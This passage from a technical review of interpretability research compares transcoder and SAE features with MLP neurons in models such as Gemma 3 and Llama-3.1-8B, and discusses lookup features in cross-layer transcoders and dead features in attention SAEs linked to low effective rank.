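which recognises $p$ and writes $p$. The original layer has no special treatment of this input. But three separate features would otherwise have to be active on it, so a single memorised feature satisfies the sparsity penalty better. Olah found that such features appear when an input is repeated often and the pressure for sparsity is strong.

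A small change to the input can reveal the difference. For example, let $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, and consider only the first three numbers. On $(1, 1, 1)$ the feature gives $(1, 1, 1)$, which is correct. If the first input rises to 1.1, the layer gives $(1.1, 1, 1)$, but the feature gives $(1.1, 1.1, 1.1)$.

The Jacobian is the table of all such responses. Each entry says how much one output number changes when one input number changes slightly. For a transcoder with encoder directions $e_f$ and decoder directions $u_f$, it is a sum over the active features:

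$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} u_f\, e_f^{\top}$$

Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between this table and the MLP's table, with each treated as one long vector. In the toy example, the layer's table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorised feature's table has ones everywhere. Their alignment is $3 / (\sqrt{3} \times 3)$, or 0.58, even though the outputs match perfectly.

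For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found an alignment of about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, the same value for the neuron features alone, and only about 0.05 for the remaining features alone. (In the paper's appendix, the remaining features reach around 0.1 across several Gemma transcoders.) In late layers, the same number of the MLP's most active neurons, with no training, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder.

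These numbers favor features that copy neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron. Olah also argues that a good transcoder shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly. If one concept uses ten neurons that each serve other concepts too, the Jacobian will contain traces of those other concepts that have nothing to do with the current text.

The test also covers only small changes. Like attribution, it can't show whether a conjunction feature switches off when one of its conditions is removed, because removing a condition usually changes the input a lot. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they did not test how well the features predict the results of interventions in general.

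### Bigrams: features that no neuron matches

A bigram is a pair of adjacent words, such as "social security" or "public health". A bigram feature has to combine the current word with the word before it, and we would expect an MLP to compute this kind of conjunction.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common bigrams, using each word alone as a counterexample. For each bigram, they searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the single unit that best distinguished it from the counterexamples. Then they checked whether the text that most strongly activated this unit contained the bigram. It did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and 0.0% of the neurons.

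The neurons still carry information about bigrams. The researchers scored each detector by how often it ranked a true bigram above a counterexample. In layer 0, the best single neuron averaged 0.891, eight neurons together reached 0.991, and a single transcoder feature reached 0.988.

One plausible explanation is that the MLP represents each bigram with a small group of neurons that also do other things, in which case the transcoder has recovered a real unit from superposition. Another is that the transcoder has memorised frequent phrases that the MLP handles with more general mechanisms, as with the repeated input in Olah's example. The conditions for memorising are present, since each phrase occurred at least 3,000 times in a sample of a billion tokens and activating one feature is sparser than activating eight.

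Results from other transcoders suggest that the match rate depends a good deal on training. In Qwen 3 4B, it was 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder and 21.7% for a variant trained to work with only part of its dictionary at a time. The two distinguished bigrams about equally well. If the MLP had one clear unit per bigram, we would expect the two training methods to produce more similar results.

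### Addition: features that copy a known circuit

Shabalin and Piotrowski started from an addition circuit that other researchers had already found in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit consists of 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, whose activity repeats with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron with a period of 10 responds the same way to 7, 17 and 27. Setting all 28 neurons to zero lowers the model's accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%.

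The 28 neurons write into a small subspace of the residual stream, and 87 of the 131,000 features in a public transcoder write there too. For 63 of these features, the decoder closely matches one of the neurons, and the feature's responses to different pairs of numbers resemble that neuron's. The other 24 have weaker matches.

| Contribution removed from the MLP's output | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
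| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 features that match a neuron | 75.2% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |

Removing only the 24 weaker features had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artifacts of incomplete training. But removing them along with the others lowered accuracy by 45 points more than removing the others alone. The two groups probably overlap, so either can partly compensate for the loss of the other. The fall to 30.6% therefore can't be attributed to the neuron features alone, although the paper's main text suggests it can.

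These features fit neither "token lookup" nor "conjunction" well. The neurons' activations vary periodically with both numbers in the sum, including numbers that attention has moved to the final position. This is quite unlike the lookup-table features that Ameisen and colleagues found for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two models may add differently, or a dictionary may split a smooth cycle into separate features that look like a lookup table.

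### Position in a line

Researchers at Anthropic found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that fire at particular distances from the start of a line, which helps the model predict where the line will break. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar features in Gemma 3 4B by wrapping passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of fixed width. Of the eight clearest features in layer 20, seven each rose and fell at the same positions as a single neuron. One of the seven matched its neuron in activity but not in weights.

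Across all layers, 142 features passed a looser test for a peak at some position, and only 27 of them (19%) were neuron features. The researchers consider that test too loose, but the lower share shows how much the result depends on choosing the cleanest cases.

In this example, the current token alone doesn't determine how many characters came before it on the line. Neuron features can therefore be strongly contextual, and those that correspond best to the MLP's own neurons are not just single-token detectors.

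### "Red" as a mixture of neurons

When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word "красное", it correctly predicts "red". Three neurons in layer 22 are active on the Russian word, and none of them represents "red" alone:

| Neuron | What activates it |
|---|---|
| 5039 | "red", but also "transparent" and related words |
| 7405 | Colour words in general |
| 10102 | Words that sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy" |

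One TopK transcoder has two features that respond specifically to "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski approximated the decoder of the first as a mixture of four neurons, with a weight of 0.68 on neuron 5039, 0.38 on neuron 7405 and smaller weights on two others. The mixture's similarity to the decoder was 0.85, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. For the second feature, a mixture of four neurons raised the similarity from 0.58 to 0.78.

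Here the transcoder seems to do what its designers intended. Each of these neurons is ambiguous on its own, but "red or transparent" combined with "colour" leaves only "red". However, the example covers only one prompt, and in a public transcoder for the same layer, the important features were instead copies of the ambiguous neurons.

### Circuits built from neurons

If neurons are reasonable units, a researcher might trace circuits through them directly, without training a dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this in Llama 3.1 8B for the subject-verb agreement task of Marks and colleagues.

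Arora and colleagues found two reasons why earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than SAE features. First, those comparisons had used the individual numbers in the MLP's output, where the contributions of all the neurons are mixed. Using the neurons' activations before that mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the usual way of estimating each unit's importance was noisy. They replaced it with a method that holds the gates, attention weights and normalization factors at their recorded values, much as attribution graphs do, and checked the resulting circuits on the original model.

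About 200 neurons were then enough for a nearly perfect circuit, about as small as one built from MLP-output SAE features. Fixing all the other neurons at their average values preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form, while fixing only the circuit's neurons removed almost all of it. Arora and colleagues did not include transcoders in this comparison.

They also traced the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which Anthropic researchers had studied with a cross-layer transcoder. They picked 23 of 257 important neurons by hand and sorted them into groups such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. A single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

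The "Dallas" group has only two neurons. Automatic descriptions link one mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. A transcoder might well have a feature for Dallas alone, so this looks like another case where its lookup would be more exact than the neurons'. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for groups of neurons that recur across tasks, which may suit such cases better than studying neurons one at a time.

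### Where transcoders still do better

Pruned neurons reproduce an MLP's output poorly. In Gemma 3 4B, their error was larger than the error from always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore trained a linear map to correct the pruned output. With this correction in every layer, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than with transcoders, although the transcoders reproduced each layer's output more accurately.

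The paper concludes that some of what transcoders capture doesn't matter for the model's behaviour. That may be right, but the linear map was trained partly to keep the model's predictions close to the original, while standard transcoder training rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity. The comparison would be fairer if the transcoders were given the same kind of correction.

Neurons are also harder to interpret outside their strongest activations. The researchers showed a language model example texts for two units and asked which unit another text belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when all the texts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the texts covered the full range of activations. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* also reports that SAE features score much better than neurons on automated tests, even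 when only the most active neurons are counted.

In all eight models tested, the best single neuron matched or beat the best transcoder feature on average across 113 classification tasks on broader concepts such as sentiment, code and toxicity. Transcoders therefore have an advantage mostly on narrow concepts, such as particular phrases.

Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they studied mainly English text and base models with up to 27 billion parameters, and that their interpretability scores come from automated judges. They also looked only at strong activations, so their results leave out anything an MLP does through many weakly active neurons.

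### Lookup tables in cross-layer transcoders

Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later MLPs, have a further reason to produce lookup features. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small network by hand so that they knew exactly how it worked. From four inputs, each either true or false, it computes

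$$(a\ \text{XOR}\ b)\ \text{AND}\ (c\ \text{XOR}\ d)$$

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Neurons in the first layer compute the two XORs, and one neuron in the second layer combines them.

Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced all the outputs perfectly, but it used eight features in the first layer and had no active features in the second. Four of the eight each activated on one complete combination of inputs that makes the answer true, and wrote the final answer directly. A researcher who read this dictionary would conclude that the network memorises input combinations, when it computes the answer in two steps.

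The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because having an active feature write to more layers adds little to the penalty. The penalty depends on the length of all the feature's decoder directions joined into one vector. Writing equally strongly to four layers instead of one doubles that length, while using four separate features would quadruple the total.

In GPT-2 Small, Lange and colleagues found that a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in layer 0 as in later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the two kinds also led to different explanations of how the model completes the MIT software license, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features fired as expected on 11 of 20 new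 texts with such lists and on none of 20 control texts, and steering them changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no equivalent features, which made the completion look like pure memorisation.

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, so the cross-layer account could be right. The explanation based on the penalty is also uncertain. In a comment on the post, another researcher described training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 with a separate penalty for each layer's decoder, which should remove the discount. This change made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers.

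Shabalin and Piotrowski found some supporting evidence in two other cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature writes to later layers, the less its encoder resembles any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This raises doubt about some of Goodfire's features for the year-comparison task, such as the one that acts only when the start year is 11. Such a narrow feature could be a real special case in GPT-2 Small or an entry in a lookup table that the transcoder created.

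### Which features have the weakest tie to the MLP?

These results suggest that the most specific lookup features are the least likely to correspond to single MLP neurons. Almost no neurons match individual bigrams, and the neurons behind "red" and "Dallas" respond to more than those concepts. Early layers, where many token and phrase features occur, also have the smallest share of features that copy single neurons. Both toy models show how sparsity can produce a lookup feature that the original network lacks.

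This is an inference, because nobody has sorted a transcoder's features by type and then compared their stability and Jacobian alignment. The low share in early layers could have another cause. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons there may be more polysemantic, in which case a token feature spread over several neurons could still be real.

The inference probably doesn't extend to all token features. In the small sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues, individual neurons fire on single words such as "for" and "something". In Gemma 3 27B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a neuron whose strongest activations are all on forms of "apology" and "apologize". A single neuron can therefore look up one word or a family of related words, but usually not an exact phrase.

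The evidence is more mixed for conjunctions. Bigrams are conjunctions too, and they match neurons less well than anything else tested. But a gated neuron multiplies two values computed from its input, so it can require two conditions. The line-position neurons also show that single neurons can depend on context. An MLP can also compute a conjunction with a group of neurons, as it may do for bigrams.

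A direct test could use one early layer and one late layer of the same model. Researchers would classify a random sample of features as single-token, phrase or context features without seeing how well they match any neuron. They would then check which features recur in a second training run. For each phrase feature, they would also remove one word of the phrase to see whether the MLP's real output changes as the transcoder predicts. If it did, the MLP would be computing the conjunction of the words even though no single neuron represents it.

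## The low rank of attention outputs and its effect on dictionaries

Training can give a transcoder features that have no counterpart in the MLP. With SAEs on attention layers, the problem is that training often leaves much of the dictionary unused. A feature that never fires on a large sample of text is called dead, and in some attention SAEs more than half of the features are dead. The OpenMOSS study *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* links dead features to the geometry of attention outputs, which vary less evenly across the available directions than MLP outputs do. If many attention features die in training, a count of feature types covers only the features that still fire.

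### Effective rank

In Llama-3.1-8B, an attention layer adds a vector of 4,096 numbers to the residual stream at each token. The researchers collected 10 million of these vectors, subtracted their mean, and used a singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary. Each direction $k$ has a singular value $\sigma_k$, which is proportional to the standard deviation along it. To get the effective rank, the researchers turned the singular values into shares and took the exponential of their entropy:

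$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

With four equal singular values, the effective rank is 4. With values of 7, 1, 1 and 1, their shares of the total are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the effective rank is 2.56, or 64% of the four dimensions. The vectors still vary in all four directions, but mostly in one. "Low rank" is therefore a loose description of attention outputs, since vectors with a low effective rank can still vary in every direction.

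The researchers give typical values of about 60% for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Dividing their results for the middle layers of several other models by each model's width gives the following percentages:

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, mixed English | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-160M, mixed English | 57% | 77% | 86% |
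| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 58% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, program code | 59% | 85% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 44% | 58% | 39% |

Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every row. But the residual stream has an even lower rank in the last two rows, so the paper's claim that attention outputs consistently have the lowest rank is too strong.

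A second test kept only the strongest directions of one output in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much of the model's prediction loss was recovered. Recovering 99% of the loss took 39.1% of the directions for attention outputs and 95.3% for MLP outputs.

### Why attention outputs have a low rank

An attention layer's final output is $W_O z_{\text{cat}}$, the heads' joined results after the output matrix. For any direction $e$ in the residual stream, let $v = W_O^{\top} e$ and let $\hat{v}$ be the same vector scaled to length one. The variance of the output along $e$ then splits into two factors:

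$$\text{Var}\left(e \cdot W_O z_{\text{cat}}\right) = \lVert v \rVert^2 \; \text{Var}\left(\hat{v} \cdot z_{\text{cat}}\right)$$

The first factor measures how much $W_O$ stretches or shrinks the variation in the heads' results, and the second measures how much those results vary. The researchers found that $W_O$ strongly affects the result and compresses the heads' results into fewer effective directions.

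They suggest that attention outputs have low rank because heads write into overlapping parts of the residual stream. In a standard attention layer, the heads' output dimensions add up to exactly the width of the stream (768 in GPT-2 Small), so any overlap between heads leaves some directions unused. An MLP's neurons can overlap and still fill the stream, since each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 of them writing into the same 768 dimensions. This argument explains how overlap would lower the rank, but it doesn't measure how much the heads overlap. The multi-token transcoder experiments gave some evidence for attention superposition, which would produce such overlap.

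The SAEs in this study were trained on the attention output after $W_O$, while those of Kissane and colleagues and Gemma Scope were trained on $z_{\text{cat}}$, before $W_O$. The study's counts of dead features may therefore overstate how many features die in SAEs trained on $z_{\text{cat}}$.

### Dead features in Llama-3.1-8B

The researchers first examined LlamaScope, a public set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B with 32,768 features each. They counted a feature as dead if it did not fire on 10 million tokens. Dead features were most common for the attention outputs of every layer and the MLP outputs of the last two layers, which were also the outputs with low effective rank. The results for the two MLP layers suggest that the problem comes from low effective rank and isn't specific to attention.

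The researchers then trained new SAEs at three depths with several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. The table shows the results for 32,768 features with 64 active per token:

| Layer | Attention: effective rank | Attention: dead | Residual stream: effective rank | Residual stream: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 76% | 3,664 | 0.06% |
| 15 | 2,506 | 55% | 3,611 | 8% |
| 23 | 2,654 | 57% | 3,634 | 0.09% |

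The two sites differ greatly, but effective rank doesn't explain all the variation in dead features. The residual stream has almost the same effective rank in layers 15 and 23, yet the share of dead features differs by a factor of nearly 90.

The share of dead features also depends heavily on training choices. In layer 15's attention dictionaries, it ranged from 15% for the smallest dictionary with 128 active features to 87% for the largest with 32. With 32 active features, quadrupling the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features raised the number of live ones only from about 5,100 to 8,400.

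The paper calls low rank a root cause of dead features, but its discussion section acknowledges that the causal mechanism is unresolved. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, identify another cause, a large average activation. For an encoder direction $w$ and an input $x$ with mean $\mu$,

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

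The first term is the same for every token. If it is strongly negative, no input can push the feature above zero, so the feature is dead before training starts. Simon and colleagues measured the size of the mean relative to the variation around it in 454 combinations of model and layer. This ratio predicted the share of features dead at the start, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 for two ways features can die. Subtracting the mean removes this cause of dead features.

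They also found evidence that low rank can cause dead features by itself. In the genomic model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance. After they subtracted the mean, 73% of the features were still dead at the start, because only features aligned with those few directions could rank among the most active. Equalizing the variance across directions eliminated the remaining dead features.

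Attention outputs are far less extreme than Evo1's activations, and Simon and colleagues studied only residual streams. The OpenMOSS researchers started their SAEs with all biases at zero, so the SAEs did not subtract the mean at first, and a large mean could account for some of the dead features. A researcher could separate the effect of the mean from that of unequal variance by training attention SAEs after subtracting the mean, and again after also equalizing the variance.

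### Active subspace initialization

The OpenMOSS researchers' remedy, active subspace initialization, changes only the directions from which the features start:

1. Collect a batch of attention outputs, subtract their mean, and find the singular directions.
2. Keep the strongest directions, usually 768 of 4,096. These span the active subspace.
3. Give every feature a random decoder direction, as usual.
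4. Remove the part of each decoder direction that lies outside the active subspace.
5. Copy the decoder directions to the encoder and train the SAE normally.

If $V$ holds the chosen directions as columns and each row of $W_D$ is one feature's decoder direction, steps 4 and 5 are

$$W_D \leftarrow W_D V V^{\top}, \qquad W_E = W_D^{\top}$$

If three-dimensional data vary mainly in the first two dimensions, projecting an initial feature of $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ onto those dimensions gives $(0.6, 0, 0)$. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has on average 19% of its squared length in a given 768-dimensional subspace, so the projection removes most of its squared length. Training can later move a feature out of the subspace. Starting from a random subspace made the SAEs worse, so restricting the initial features to fewer dimensions helps only if the data mainly vary in those dimensions.

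The researchers compared their method with ordinary TopK training and with an auxiliary loss, a common remedy that trains dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones have missed. These are their averages for layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 features and 50 active per token:

| Training | Dead features | Normalized reconstruction error | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
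| Ordinary | 16,144 | 0.334 | 0.0084 |
| Auxiliary loss | 55 | 0.322 | 0.0080 |
| Active subspace initialization | 4 | 0.317 | 0.0078 |

With the new method, about 16,000 features came into use, but the reconstruction error fell by only 5%. The additional features either account for little of the layer's output or represent information that the old dictionary already contained, less neatly divided.

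The method also leaves more dead features than the auxiliary loss in some other layers. In layer 7, it reduced them from 25,836 to 5,308, while the auxiliary loss left only 98. The paper's headline result, a fall from 87% dead features to under 1% in a dictionary of a million, also required SparseAdam, an optimizer that updates a feature only when it is active. Ordinary optimizers keep a running average of past updates even for inactive features, and this outdated information can destabilize a feature when it fires again.

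The initialization helped little when training started with many active features and gradually reduced their number. It also made little difference for the residual stream of layer 15, which has a high effective rank.

### What a count of live features might miss

Dead features probably matter when comparing feature types, because the remaining features seem unlikely to be a fair sample of what an attention layer represents. A dictionary has limited capacity and is trained for low average error. A feature that fires often or strongly reduces that error more than one that fires once in a million tokens.

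Suppose an attention layer represents 1,000 common topics and 9,000 rare induction patterns, and a dictionary learns 900 of each. Induction would make up half of the dictionary's live features but 90% of what the layer represents. Kissane and colleagues' estimate that induction features make up about 5% of one dictionary has the same limitation, because it covers only features that fire. Such a dictionary may well miss induction features for rare tokens, which would make the estimate too low for the layer as a whole. The estimate could instead be too high if topic features were harder to learn.

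An attention dictionary and an MLP dictionary of the same nominal size can also have very different numbers of live features, and the one with fewer may have to merge features that the other separates. A fair comparison would match the number of live features as well as the number active per token.

The boundary between dead and rare features is also unclear. A feature for a phrase that occurs once in 50 million tokens will usually look dead in a sample of 10 million. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found that some features counted as dead still fired occasionally. The paper interprets these features as a sign of poor training, so a feature that rarely fires may not represent something rare.

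Nobody appears to have tested whether dead features bias a count of attention feature types. The closest evidence for attention comes from *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, which compared ordinary and repaired dictionaries. Without knowing which dictionary a feature came from, the researchers scored 50 random features from each on a five-point scale for how consistent their example texts were. In the repaired dictionary, 31 features scored 4 or 5, compared with 30 in the ordinary one. This suggests that the repair did not make the features less coherent, but the researchers did not sort the features by type, such as induction or context.

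The second check was whether the features pointed into the dead subspace, the directions in which attention outputs hardly vary. The repaired dictionary had about 25,500 live features in this comparison, and the ordinary one had about 10,400. In both, at least 96% of the live features had a cosine similarity below 0.05 to the dead subspace, and none exceeded 0.15. The additional features therefore lie mostly in the same active subspace as the ordinary dictionary's features. They could still be new kinds of feature, because a subspace can contain many more features than it has dimensions.

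The repair could even disfavour rare features, because it selects directions by their variance. A feature that fires with strength 10 on one token in a million adds about 0.0001 to the variance along its direction. One that fires with strength 1 on every tenth token adds about 0.1, a thousand times as much. The rare feature's direction could easily fall outside the 768 with the highest variance. The researchers found slightly lower reconstruction error in the dead subspace after the repair, but losing a feature this rare would barely change an average over all tokens.

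Results from the protein model ESM3 give more direct evidence that dead features can reduce what a dictionary captures. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a closely matching feature. An ordinary dictionary with 2,048 features captured 61, and one trained after subtracting the mean captured 100. An ordinary dictionary four times as large captured only 73. However, these SAEs read the residual stream, and subtracting the mean addressed a large mean, not low rank.

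A similar test for attention could use induction features. Researchers would repeat the behavioural test for "board" on a list of tokens, from common to very rare, in an ordinary and a repaired dictionary for the same layer. If the repaired dictionary had induction features for many more of the rare tokens, earlier counts of induction features would have been too low. Researchers would also need to sort a random sample of the newly live features by type to find any that fit no known family.

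### Rank within a single prompt

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) measures a different kind of effective rank, that of the covariance matrix of the residual stream across all positions of one multiple-choice prompt. This rank is high when the positions differ in many ways and low when a few shared patterns explain most of the differences. In 14 models, it typically falls to a minimum in an interior layer and then rises again. Eliasof calls this minimum the bottleneck.

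Eliasof also measured the effective rank of the residual stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At the bottleneck, attention raised the effective rank by 5.4% on average (95% interval 1.3% to 10.6%), and the MLP lowered it by 6.6% (1.7% to 12.9%). Attention raised the rank and the MLP lowered it in both models on each of three datasets.

An attention layer with low-rank outputs raises the rank of the stream, while an MLP with high-rank outputs lowers it. This is possible because the effect of an update depends on where the stream already varies. Suppose the stream varies in two directions, with variances of 9 and 1. Eliasof calculates each direction's share from variances, not standard deviations, so the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the effective rank is 1.38.

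| Update | Variances afterwards | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 and 1 | 1.38 |
| Strengthens only the weaker direction | 9 and 4 | 1.85 |
| Strengthens only the stronger direction | 16 and 1 | 1.25 |

Both updates have a rank of 1, yet one raises the stream's effective rank and the other lowers it. The two studies also cover different samples. An attention layer's outputs can lie mostly in a limited set of directions over millions of tokens from many texts and still make the positions in one prompt more varied, for instance by adding different information to each. An MLP's outputs can span nearly all directions across many texts and still strengthen a pattern shared by most positions in one prompt. Neither measurement shows what the features represent, so the result isn't evidence that attention retrieves information or that MLPs combine it.

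The experiments also cover only 240 questions from three multiple-choice datasets and two models, with results for only one stage of each model. Pythia-2.8B computes attention and the MLP in parallel, so its MLP never reads the stream after attention. The split between the two changes in that model depends on adding the attention output first, and adding the MLP output first could give different values. This objection doesn't apply to Qwen2.5-7B, whose MLP does read the stream after attention, and the changes had the same signs in both models.
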